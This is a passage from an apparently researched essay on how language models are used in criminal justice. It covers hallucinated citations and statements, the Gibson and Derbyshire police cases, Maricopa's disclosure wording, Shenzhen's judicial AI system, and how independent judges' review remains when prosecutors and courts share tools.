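The public defender's office represented McGrath but didn't report the errors in the prosecution's brief for 78 days, and did so only after discovering the false citations in Kjoller's case. If Maxwell had cited real cases in Kjoller's case, perhaps nobody would have gone back to McGrath's brief. Kjoller also had help from a non-profit organisation, Payne's case had reached a state's highest court, and the English boy had lawyers who took his case to the High Court. Prosecutors' filings are unlikely to get that much scrutiny when a suspect pleads guilty to shop theft within a few weeks.

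People do sometimes catch wrong accounts of evidence. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that a defence lawyer in New Mexico used ChatGPT to summarise his client's murder trial. His brief contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist, and the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000. The invented witnesses were about as easy to notice as an invented case, because the trial record showed who had testified and the prosecutors had been there. An omitted witness would have been much harder to notice.

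An error in a summary at the charging stage is even less likely to be discovered. If the prosecutor's note in Lind's case cited *Ivey* correctly but repeated the sentence that Lind "made no attempt to pay", every citation would pass both levels of verification, but the note would still be wrong about the most important fact. Her lawyer could prove the mistake only by getting the till log.

Models tend to invent cases when they have no source to work from. A summary starts from the file, so it may contain fewer inventions per page, even from the same model. An office therefore needs to measure invented cases and summary errors separately.

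Better software could make invented cases an even poorer guide to whether prosecutors read the cases they cite, because it could reduce the number of invented cases even if prosecutors read no more than before. A program that looks up every citation in a law database can remove nearly all the invented cases before anyone files the brief. That would be a real improvement, but misdescribed cases could remain. Nevada County's prosecutors now use an AI tool from a legal research company, and Wilson expects it to reduce errors. Mary-Beth Moylan, a law professor, told The Sacramento Bee that such tools can still miss which parts of a ruling a judge meant to emphasise.

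To estimate the hidden errors, someone would have to choose filings at random, read every cited case and compare every statement of fact with the evidence. The sample should include filings from before prosecutors had language models, because lawyers misdescribed cases then too and nobody seems to know how often. If the checkers found no serious error in 300 recent filings, the share of all recent filings with such an error would probably be below 1%. Nevada County's audit of 18 months of briefs might have provided a first estimate if the office had explained how it chose the briefs and published the errors it found.

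## Knowing which text a machine wrote

A prosecutor who drafts a brief with a language model knows that its citations may be made up. She has no such warning when a police officer sends her a witness statement that a model wrote, because it looks like the witness's own words. She lacks the statement's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from, including whether a machine wrote or altered it.

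Whether a person or a model wrote a passage matters to a reviewer because they make different mistakes. A frightened witness may misjudge someone's height or confuse the order of events, and prosecutors learn to allow for this. A model may add a description that the witness never gave, because most statements contain one. A prosecutor who thinks the description came from the witness will ask how good the light was, but won't think to ask whether the witness said it at all.

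In the invented shop theft case, the security guard might tell an officer "I didn't see her pay", and a model might turn this into "she made no attempt to pay". The prosecutor would then think the guard had seen that Mara Lind didn't try to pay. If the prosecutor knew a model had worded it, she would have a reason to play the recording of the guard's interview.

Whether a person or a machine wrote the text also affects how much weight to give two matching statements. If two guards each have a 10% chance of being wrong about whether Lind stopped at the till, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if a model added the same claim to both statements, the second statement adds no support for it.

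### A victim's statement written with Copilot

*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the clearest English example, *R v Gibson*, which the court decided on 22 September 2026. Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to four offences, including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer quoted the sentencing guideline, told the model to meet the guideline's higher harm category, and asked for text that would "make a judge or reader weep".

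The court called this "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case. It still rejected this ground of appeal because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only a few facts that the victim had given in her interview, such as that Gibson wore a balaclava. The officer is no longer on frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

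Because the statement drew on the interview, a prosecutor who checked each fact against the transcript might have found little wrong with it. The distortion was mostly in which facts were selected and emphasized, and the officer's instructions prove its purpose. The judge noticed because the writing was overdone. If the officer had asked for restrained wording, the statement might have been more persuasive and nobody might have questioned it.

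Officers regularly write statements for witnesses. Dolan and Hill explain that this is proper if the statement reflects the witness's own uninfluenced account and keeps to facts, and if the witness reads or hears it before signing it as true. A model could help write a statement that meets these conditions. The signature is a useful check because the witness is often the only person who remembers the event. But a tired victim may not notice one added detail in two pages of fluent text, or may come to accept it as her own memory.

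### The Hertfordshire evaluation

Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested ADA, a tool designed to turn the audio of video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into summary documents, including the standard witness statement form. Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird evaluated the first version. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI statements were less readable than the average statement written by an officer, and that the tool sometimes hallucinated.

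*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the hallucinations: "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody in the interview had described the woman. A reviewer would probably pass over such an ordinary sentence, but if the case depended on identification and the woman turned out to be tall and blonde, a defence lawyer could use the mismatch against a witness who had said nothing wrong.

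The evaluation is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the published summary gives no error rate. Calder and colleagues point out that the comparison also used statements from different interviews, which may explain part of the difference in readability. In a better test, officers and the tool would write statements from the same recordings, and someone else would mark every addition and omission in both sets. The result might favour the tool, since officers leave things out too. Hertfordshire is developing a second version, which should make fewer mistakes.

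### The Derbyshire allegations

The best-known English investigation is in Derbyshire, and so far it involves only allegations. In June 2026, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (Police Professional, 2026) reported that Derbyshire Constabulary had removed an officer from frontline duties. The force was investigating an allegation that the officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. No one had been arrested.

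By late August the allegation was more specific. According to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the officer, a detective, allegedly instructed a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions were under review, though the detective had not been charged. Those convictions may still be safe, since the other evidence may be sufficient. If the allegation is true, however, prosecutors may have applied the charging test correctly to misleading material.

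A second Derbyshire inquiry became public in October. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations between May 2025 and June 2026. The watchdog has made no finding. The detective appears to be a different officer from the one in the first inquiry, and *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, a short online summary, also states this. Dolan and Hill don't name the force in *Gibson*, so that case may be unrelated to either inquiry.

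The October allegation concerns the detective's reasons for decisions, which prosecutors and courts may later want to examine. If a model wrote the justification for a decision, the record may not show why the detective made it.

Derbyshire police approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers didn't enter operational, sensitive or personal data. An officer probably couldn't draft a useful report about a case without entering some. A rule like this may lead officers either to avoid the tool or to use it without saying so. In the second case, prosecutors would have no record of which text the tool wrote.

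### The pause in police use

National police leaders told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. International Business Times UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported the pause on 8 June, citing the Financial Times, though it is sometimes dated to August 2026, when Police Professional described it.

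Alex Murray, who heads the national Police.AI centre, said forces needed to slow down and have the tools properly assessed. The pause is probably temporary, because the centre is developing tools to prepare and quality-check case files. It planned to begin pilots in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027.

A pause doesn't help a prosecutor with files that officers prepared before it. If nobody recorded the use of AI at the time, she would have to ask the officer, who may not remember or may have a reason not to say. Senior officers can also be wrong about what their own force did. When West Midlands Police prepared material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters, the force relied on a football match that Copilot had invented. Calder and colleagues quote a letter to Parliament in which the chief constable explained that the force had believed the match came from a Google search.

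### One added sentence, from interview to sentence

Calder and colleagues identify 15 policing tasks that LLMs could perform and 17 risks, which they illustrate with 42 examples from the criminal process in England and Wales. Most of these examples are possibilities they reasoned out, so the study shows where errors could matter but not how common they are.

A sentence added to a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. The defence lawyer may then read the same statement and advise the suspect to plead guilty. According to official figures that Calder and colleagues cite, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. In those cases no witness testifies at trial, and the court may sentence the defendant from a case summary that repeats the addition. The error could later influence a risk assessment, a prisoner's security category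 or a parole decision.

Additions can also ruin a good case. If a witness contradicts her statement in court, the defence will use the difference to attack her credibility, even if she has been consistent and the model changed her account. Omissions can be just as harmful. A model's safety filters might remove a swear word from a transcript when the prosecution needs the exact words to prove the offence.

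Calder and colleagues say that if an officer removes a sentence the software invented before the witness signs, the earlier version should still appear as a draft on the schedule of unused material. The defence could then suggest that the witness had changed her story. A record showing that the sentence came from the software would largely answer that suggestion, so good provenance records can protect the prosecution as well as the defence.

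Hertfordshire found that it had to disclose every version of the transcripts and statements that officers produced with ADA. This adds work for disclosure officers and the Crown Prosecution Service, which reduces any time the tool saves. Calder and colleagues warn that a long series of drafts might make it look as if the police had influenced the witness. A single generated draft that the officer and witness then correct would be easier to defend than a long conversation with a chatbot.

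### Maricopa County's disclosure wording

Police in the United States increasingly use software to draft arrest reports. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that do so. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, the practice came up in court because officers disclosed it.

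In the first case, a trooper arrested Anthony Quidera for drink-driving on 29 October 2026. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that the trooper described a smell of alcohol and a car going over 100 mph and driving on the left shoulder. The trooper's statement ended with a note that Truleo AI had helped generate the report and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had authored the allegations. He couldn't determine probable cause, so he released Quidera, who then missed his trial date. Fenzel didn't rule out the case returning to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

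Fenzel was right that the note gave him little information. He couldn't tell from it whether the software had tidied the trooper's own sentences or written new ones from a recording. But he would likely have found probable cause if the trooper had used the same software and not mentioned it. If courts trust reports less when officers disclose the software, officers will learn not to disclose it. Asking the trooper to confirm the speed, the driving and the smell under oath would have dealt with the doubt without penalising honesty.

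On 10 November, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a proposed AI disclosure. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) revealed the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) describes the disclosure's wording. The officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. The officer also states that all factual information came from their own investigation, that AI did not establish facts or determine probable cause, and that they take full responsibility for the report. Tom Van Dorn, who wrote the email, acknowledged that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges expected.

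Maricopa's wording is the same for every report, so a judge can't learn from it how much of a particular report the software wrote, which is what Fenzel wanted to know. It may also be untrue for some tools. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, does much more than correct grammar, because it generates a narrative from the audio of an officer's body camera. TechSpot mentions a Utah report in which software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, after the microphone picked up a Disney film. Somebody caught the mistake before the officer submitted the report, but it shows that these tools can add details that the officer didn't supply, taken from a recording. An officer who used such a tool and signed Maricopa's wording could be making a false statement.

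Fenzel's second decision came after the email. Police in Gilbert arrested Vivian Rodriguez on 12 November after a family dispute in which she allegedly held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer disclosed using Draft One and said they had reviewed and edited the report. Fenzel found no probable cause for aggravated assault, mainly on the ordinary legal ground that the report didn't show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury. According to the report, Rodriguez had made no specific threats and hadn't moved towards that person.

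He did find probable cause for two lesser charges, but wrote that the evidence had limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. The two decisions suggest that one commissioner will give AI reports less weight until officers explain what the software did, but they don't amount to a rule against such reports.

### What the defence can contest

Equality of arms means that each side has a fair chance to contest the other's case. A defendant must be able to answer what the prosecution relies on, but the two sides don't need the same money or software. In Maricopa, the disclosure at the end of each report at least gave the defence something to ask about.

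Defendants in Shanghai often have less than that, because their lawyers can't use the "206" system and may not know that prosecutors have consulted it. Wu and Lin add that the lawyers can't challenge its algorithms and that suppliers withhold how it works as a trade secret, although the public pays for it. They recommend giving the defence access to such tools.

Lawyers need to know about the software first, since they can't ask for records of a tool they have never heard of. After that, a defence lawyer may need much less information than the supplier fears. To contest a predicted sentence of ten months, she mainly needs the details the prosecutor entered and the list of past cases the software matched. If the entry for the victim's forgiveness is blank but she has the victim's letter, she can show the mistake without seeing any code. Ideally, the prosecutor would then rerun the prediction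 with the correct entry and give her the new result.

This wouldn't be enough if the fault lay in the model, such as a tendency to predict longer prison sentences for unemployed people. A lawyer with one case could hardly detect that, even with the code. An outside body that could test the system on thousands of cases would have a much better chance.

Witnesses can also repeat machine-written words in court. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to...* describes *R v FGD*, in which a prosecution witness used AI to generate questions challenging their account, along with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal reversed a decision to halt the case, but it warned that preparing in this way can amount to prohibited coaching. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the preparation can't ask the witness which answers they rehearsed.

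### Which uses to disclose

Courts disagree about whether lawyers should disclose AI use in their filings. Kenosha County's policy required disclosure, and the district attorney there was sanctioned partly for breaking it. Since December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada has asked for a declaration in filings that contain AI-generated text, but not for tools that only edit documents or recognise speech. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a special certificate but decided in 2024 not to adopt one.

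Dolan and Hill report that some coroners in England have issued their own directions on AI-generated submissions. House of Lords committees, which are not courts, now expect people who submit written evidence to say if they used AI. Dolan and Hill suggest that witnesses could similarly use their signed statement of truth to confirm that the words are their own or to disclose the help they had.

The case for disclosing every use is that the rule is simple. Nobody has to decide whether a use was important, and an officer or lawyer can't hide a serious use by calling it minor. The main objection is that ordinary word processors, search engines and transcription software now include AI, so nearly every document would carry a notice.

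Putting a notice on nearly every document gives readers little help in deciding which ones to check. Suppose a model has added or changed a fact in 50 of an office's 1,000 documents. If 950 documents carry a notice, including all 50, a document with a notice has about a 5.3% chance of containing such a change, compared with 5% for a document picked at random. Readers would soon ignore the notices. If only the 200 documents in which a model wrote or reworded an account of the facts carried a notice, and these included all 50, the chance would be 25%, which is high enough to justify checking.

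Another objection is that the law normally protects internal work product, the notes and drafts that lawyers prepare for a case. A prosecutor's prompts might reveal which witness she considers weak or what plea she would accept. This is a good reason not to disclose everything she types into a research tool, but a much weaker reason to withhold drafts of a witness's statement, because these record the witness's account and not the lawyer's thinking. The protection also doesn't remove the duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence.

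The best disclosure rule probably depends on the type of text. A judge can test a legal argument by reading the cited cases, so disclosing that a model wrote it adds fairly little. A witness statement is valuable because it is a particular person's account, so the defence and the court should know if a model worded any of it. A model's recommendation of a charge or sentence falls between the two. The office should always keep a record of the recommendation, and should tell the defence if a prosecutor uses it in plea talks or in court.

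### What a useful record contains

Police Professional lists questions that a defence lawyer might ask, such as what information the officer gave the AI, what it produced, and whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence. A model's later explanation of its answer can't replace a record of these details. Calder and colleagues would add the tool's version and settings to the record, since the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the tool before trial. They also note that officers sometimes use several tools in a row, for example by translating an interview before a model turns it into a statement.

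For the guard's statement in Lind's case, a record could look like this:

| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Audio of the guard's interview, 14 minutes, in English |
| Tool | Name, version and settings, with any transcription or translation software |
| Instructions | "Write a statement in time order using only what the witness says" |
| First output | Full text, including "she made no attempt to pay" |
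| Changes | The guard replaced this with "I did not see her pay" |
| Check | The officer compared the text with the audio, and the guard read and signed it |

Most of this would take an officer no extra time if the software saved it automatically. California already requires some of it. Under SB 524, in force since January 2026, police must keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version. They must also keep a record of who used the tool and which recordings the draft was based on.

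The prosecutor doesn't need to read the whole record in every case. She could learn from a short note on the statement that a model wrote the first draft from a recording and that the witness changed one sentence. She could then open the record and see that the change was about payment, the main issue in the case.

Records like this cover only tools the force has approved. An officer who pastes an interview into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record of this in the file, and the wording of a statement does not reliably show who wrote it. Prosecutors could still find some of these cases by regularly checking a random sample of statements, including those with no notice of AI use, against the interview recordings.

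## Judges who use the same kind of tool

If a model adds a sentence to a witness statement and both the officer and the prosecutor miss it, a judge may still catch it. The judge's review is most useful if it is independent, meaning its errors do not come from the same source as the prosecutor's.

Suppose prosecutors miss 10% of the errors in their files and judges would also miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, judges will miss a tenth of what prosecutors missed, and 1% of the errors will survive. If both miss the same ones, 10% will survive and the judge's review will have added nothing. The general sum is:

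share of errors that survive = share the prosecutor misses × share of those that the judge also misses

Suppose a researcher gives the same 1,000 errors to a prosecutor and a judge:

| How the judge's misses relate to the prosecutor's | Errors the judge misses | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 10 |
| Half are the same | 100 | 50 |
| All are the same | 100 | 100 |

The judge misses 100 errors in every row, so a test of judges alone can't show how independent they are.

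A judge can repeat a prosecutor's error without using the same software. In Georgia, a judge signed an order containing false citations that a prosecutor had drafted with AI. In the invented shop theft case, a magistrate who read only the prosecutor's summary wouldn't learn that the till had declined Mara Lind's card. A magistrate who used the same model as the prosecutor but also opened the till log would be a much better check. Using a different model might help less than expected, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may misread the same blurred scan.

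Chinese courts rarely acquit defendants. Zhu notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* that courts declared 294 people not guilty in 2025 and that prosecutors withdrew charges against another 1,235. Prosecutors charged about 4,800 people for every acquittal. They had already dropped many weak cases, but with so few acquittals, it would be hard to notice if shared software made judges less likely to disagree with prosecutors.

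### Who decides first in Shenzhen

The courts in Shenzhen, a city of about 18 million people, have gone further than most in building an LLM into judges' daily work. Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026) summarises a September 2026 white paper on the system. The courts introduced the system for civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later added administrative and criminal cases. The developers divided a judge's work into five stages and 85 procedures.

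The software first checks whether a new claim meets the filing requirements. It then extracts the parties, dates, amounts and evidence from the electronic file. Before the hearing, it lists the disputed issues and suggests questions for the judge to ask. After the hearing, it can draft the judgment.

The judge has to start that draft. The courts' rules require the judge to settle the facts, the law and the outcome first, and forbid the system from generating a conclusion at the press of a button. In *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for visiting legislators, the Hong Kong legislature's research office likewise reports that the software drafts the judgment from information the judge has confirmed and the result the judge has chosen.

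Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe three steps: the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. This resembles the remedy with the most evidence behind it, which is to have people make a judgment before they see a machine's answer. Deciding first should keep the model's output from determining the result.

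But the judge has usually seen the model's work before making that first decision. If the software's account of Lind's case left out the till log, the judge might rely on that account to decide that she was dishonest, and only then ask for a draft explaining why.

Liu and Li also worry about the second step. A judge who has to write out why Lind was dishonest may get stuck on the declined card and change her mind, whereas a model given the result "guilty" will write fluent reasons for it. Liu and Li argue that this could reinforce errors in the judge's first view, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. In an interview for 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), Liu said the effect was a concern but there was not enough evidence to confirm it. A court could reduce the risk by having the model write the best case against the judge's provisional decision before it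 drafts reasons in favour.

The software can also detect problems that a judge might miss. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* quotes a senior Shenzhen judge, Fu Luqi, who said the software found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates and prompted her to ask about them at the hearing.

Other Chinese courts may divide the work differently. CGTN (2025) describes a judge, Zhao Yating, who generated more than 70% of a draft judgment in a property case with one click after the hearing. She called "the reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory. The report doesn't mention whether she had decided the case before she generated the draft. It would be odd to praise the software for an outcome she had already chosen, but if she hadn't yet decided, the software had made a recommendation.

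Liu thinks the risk of factual hallucinations in Shenzhen's system is very low. The software retrieves law from official databases, and Chinese judges don't cite earlier cases in their reasons, so the model has fewer opportunities to invent one. This is a good reason to expect few invented citations, but it doesn't show whether the model applies the law correctly to the facts.

Shenzhen has started to add agents to the system. Guidelines from the court and its research partners forbid anyone to delegate judicial decisions to an agent or bypass its audit trail, according to SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. The courts also record the system's analysis and the judge's decisions. These records could be used to count how often judges changed a draft, but the reported results don't include that figure.

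### What 744 cases per judge means

Shenzhen's judges concluded an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Zheng adds in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the 2025 figure was 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The white paper attributes the rise partly to AI and partly to better case management, specialised trial teams and efforts to motivate staff.

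Part of the rise seems to come from dividing the cases among fewer judges. The courts concluded 773,828 cases in 2025, so an average of 744 implies about 1,040 judges. In late 2024, Newsgd reported that there were 1,173. According to the same report, the courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases in the system's first three months than a year earlier, but the average per judge rose by 48.5%. These figures imply that the number of judges in the calculation fell by about 12%, which alone would raise the average by 13%.

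The 2024 starting point is also uncertain. A rise of 249 implies 495 cases per judge that year, but Newsgd reports nearly 600. With 600 as the base, the increase would be about 24% instead of 50%. One figure may count the cases judges had open, while the other counts the cases they finished.

Courts across China also concluded 8.9% more cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). For first-instance civil and commercial cases, the rise was 18.9%, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2026). A judge can finish more cases only if people bring more or the court has a backlog, so some of Shenzhen's increase probably reflects demand.

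Judges who handle small loan claims told Liu that the system was of little use because those cases need little reasoning. If many of the additional cases were small loan claims, judges could have closed them quickly without AI. A breakdown of the additional cases by type would help to settle this.

For a rough comparison, the randomised trial in Pakistan by Mehmood and colleagues found a gain of 6.3% in a district with the median share of trained judges. Shenzhen's system covers more of a judge's work and could well have a larger effect. But unless it was several times more useful than JudgeGPT, something else would have to explain most of a 50% rise.

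The rise also leaves judges less time to check the software. If a judge works 250 eight-hour days, 495 cases allow about four hours each, and 744 allow about two hours and 40 minutes. That includes reading the file, holding any hearing, and deciding. Assistants do some of this work, so the real figures are higher, but the time per case still fell by a third.

The software might have saved all 81 minutes. Newsgd reports that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If that applied to one document per case, it would account for 55 of the 81 minutes, and faster reading could account for the rest. Judges would then have as much time as before for everything else. But five minutes isn't long enough to compare a judgment with a thick file, so the saving may depend on judges trusting the draft.

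Shenzhen's appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. These figures are encouraging, but the national appeal rate in first-instance civil and commercial cases also fell, by 19.5% in 2025, as 冯 (2026) reports in *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*.

The fall in changed judgments is harder to interpret because the city's Intermediate Court, which hears appeals from the district courts, uses the same system. Fewer judgments may be changed because the judgments are better, or because the software makes the same mistakes in both courts. To separate these explanations, judges from another province could review a random sample of the files without the software.

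Even a reliable answer would mostly concern civil disputes, because criminal cases make up about 4% of the work of China's courts, according to Zhu's figures. Shenzhen's results therefore can't show that its software is safe for deciding whether someone is guilty.

According to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), 23 courts in 11 provinces are testing the Shenzhen system's functions through the national case-handling platform. A shared platform makes it easier to correct a fault everywhere at once. But until someone finds the fault, judges in different provinces may make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look like settled practice.

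### The Supreme People's Court's own model

The Supreme People's Court also has its own model, Faxin, which it unveiled in November 2024. Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024) reports that the model's database contains 320 million legal documents and other materials, totaling 3.67 trillion Chinese characters. The court's publishing house, the People's Court Press, developed the model with a laboratory at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a company with roots in the university.

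Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* identifies four main sources of data: the public database of judgments, a smaller collection of selected cases, a legal reference library, and an internal service that answers judges' questions. The public database holds nearly 160 million decisions. These sources are authoritative, but the model's answers can still be wrong.

No test results for Faxin seem to be public. An editor at the People's Court Press said the model had significantly improved efficiency and quality at a court in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's report gives no figures. Sprick looked at LawBench, a Chinese test of legal language models, and found that the models it covers predicted criminal sentences well but did much worse at citing or applying the right article of law. Faxin might do better, especially with retrieval, but its developers would have to publish a score to show this.

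Publishing more judgments would give outsiders another way to check, because researchers could compare reasons written before and after a court adopted the software. Liu wants Chinese courts to publish every judgment. They put 19.2 million documents online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. However, the judgments that developers use to train future models may contain a good deal of text from earlier models, because Shenzhen's system had already helped to draft 678,000 documents by August 2026.

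Figures on AI use in courts are easy to misread. Sprick cites a 2023 report in which 97% of Chinese courts used software that suggests similar cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. These are shares of courts, so a court where one judge had tried a tool might count the same as one where everybody used it daily. The 98% may also include programs that fill in templates, since the report came out before Faxin and Shenzhen's system. Caixin's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) cites a survey in which 88% of 404 legal professionals said they used AI, but the respondents were not a sample of judges.

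Shenzhen's system covers over 90% of the *types* of case, while Newsgd reported in 2024 that judges had used it in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. By August 2026, the courts said it had "deeply" assisted more than 700,000 cases. At the 2025 rate, they would have concluded about 1.7 million cases in that time, so the system deeply assisted roughly four in ten. The 95% presumably includes cases in which the software did something minor, such as checking the filing.

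### The Crown Court pilot

England and Wales are at a much earlier stage. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a pilot of AI in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. A Sky News report carried by Black Country Radio describes "AI legal assistants" for routine work such as research and case analysis. The ministry will develop them with British legal experts and AI companies. Judges plan to use a separate tool that finds cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings.

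The main stated limit is that the assistants will begin in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and must meet the standard that judges and lawyers require before anyone considers them for wider use. A sandbox is a good place to measure errors because a wrong case analysis there can't affect a defendant. But sandbox testing can't show how people will review the output under pressure, and the Crown Court is under heavy pressure, with a backlog that passed 80,000 cases in 2026, up from 38,108 in 2019.

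The listing tool seems less risky because it arranges hearings and doesn't assess guilt. It could still cause harm by marking a case as ready when the police haven't finished disclosure. A judge could catch this by asking both sides whether they are ready before fixing the date.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the emphasis on safety on the condition that there is a thorough evaluation, publication of the results and of AI's effects on the justice system, and robust safeguards. It also says that technology can't replace funding and court staff. Publication may be the most important condition, given how little the CPS has released about its own drafting tool. The evaluation would be more useful if it gave prosecutors and judges the same planted errors and counted how many both groups missed.

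The ministry describes the users as legal professionals and staff, which could include the prosecution, the defence and the judge's team. Giving the assistant to both the prosecution and the defence would be fairer than giving it to only one side. But if all three groups relied on it to analyse the same file, they might all overlook the same document.

### Judges' own errors

Judges have made the same mistakes with AI as prosecutors. Techyes refers to at least two American federal judges who had to admit errors and adopt new policies in 2025. The two were Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, and both cases were civil. That October, Senator Charles Grassley released letters in which the judges explained what had happened.

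Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders. His opinion contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. According to his letter, an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and the court released the draft before his staff had completed their usual review. Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and this draft also became public before the final checks.

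Both chambers had a review procedure, but nothing prevented staff from releasing an order without following it. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders within days. Wingate's new procedure requires a second law clerk to review each draft, with copies of the cited cases attached. This comes close to an independent check if the second clerk reads the cases and doesn't rely on the first clerk's description of them.

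In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had used a chatbot to write part of the judgment. He had left in the chatbot's note that the section was ready to copy and paste. The appeal court couldn't tell how much of the reasoning was his own, and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Only the judge reviewed that judgment before it came out, and he apparently didn't read the final text closely enough to notice a sentence addressed to him. The appeal worked as an independent check because the appeal judges read the judgment afresh, but that sentence gave them an unusually obvious clue. If he had deleted it, they would have had much less reason to question the rest, even though he might have relied on the chatbot just as heavily.

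### Do prosecutors and courts share tools?

The clearest documented case of prosecutors and judges sharing a tool is Shanghai's "206" system, which both can consult about sentencing. But it works mainly by matching similar cases, so it doesn't show how they would share an LLM.

Some newer tools are built on related models. Sprick writes that Faxin builds on MiniCPM, which he traces to Alibaba's Qwen, and prosecutors in Shandong also use Qwen models. This shared origin is a reason to test for shared errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist, because further training can change a model a great deal. In England, the judiciary's 2025 guidance on AI made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to judges. CPS staff had tried Copilot a year earlier, and police forces have used it too, but this doesn't show that a judge and a prosecutor used Copilot on the same case.

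Institutions also share data. In Legal Daily's *2026政法智能化建设技术装备及成果展经验分享摘编* (2026), an official from Sichuan describes a platform that combines core case data from the police, prosecutors, courts and justice departments. This kind of access is older than LLMs. Chen (2022) reported in the South China Morning Post that the national "smart court" system could access police and prosecutors' databases.

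Sharing the original file is harmless and usually necessary, because a judge needs the same evidence as the prosecutor, but sharing what software has extracted from it is riskier. Suppose the prosecutor's software reads a handwritten "8" as a "3" in the list of stolen goods. If the court's system imports that number, the judge will see the same mistake. If the court's system reads the page again with a different model, it may get the number right, and both offices would then know to check that entry.

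Shanghai's courts seem to be buying their own LLM-era tools. Their procurement specification, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, specifies software that extracts the key elements of a case and lets the judge edit them. The city's procuratorate has ordered similar functions separately. The two systems may make different errors, so one could help reveal the other's mistakes, but this benefit would shrink if the same company won both contracts or if one system copied its case details from the other.

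No public document seems to show an LLM supplier serving both the prosecutor and the judge in the same criminal case, but such cases could still exist, because official descriptions often omit suppliers' names and the models behind their products. Shenzhen's courts, for example, developed their system with an outside company that Liu doesn't name. Liu also says that many judges in China and abroad privately use commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and an official list of suppliers wouldn't include those.

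Chen and Xu (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, argue that human leadership must mean more than a judge signing a machine's conclusion. They point out that even a summary or a ranking of cases affects what a judge sees first, and they want the parties to be able to challenge any output that affects their rights. The defence is often the best independent check, because the defendant may know something that isn't in any shared database. A court could show both sides the software's list of key evidence before the hearing and ask what is missing, and Lind would then ask for the till log.

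## What the rules require of human review

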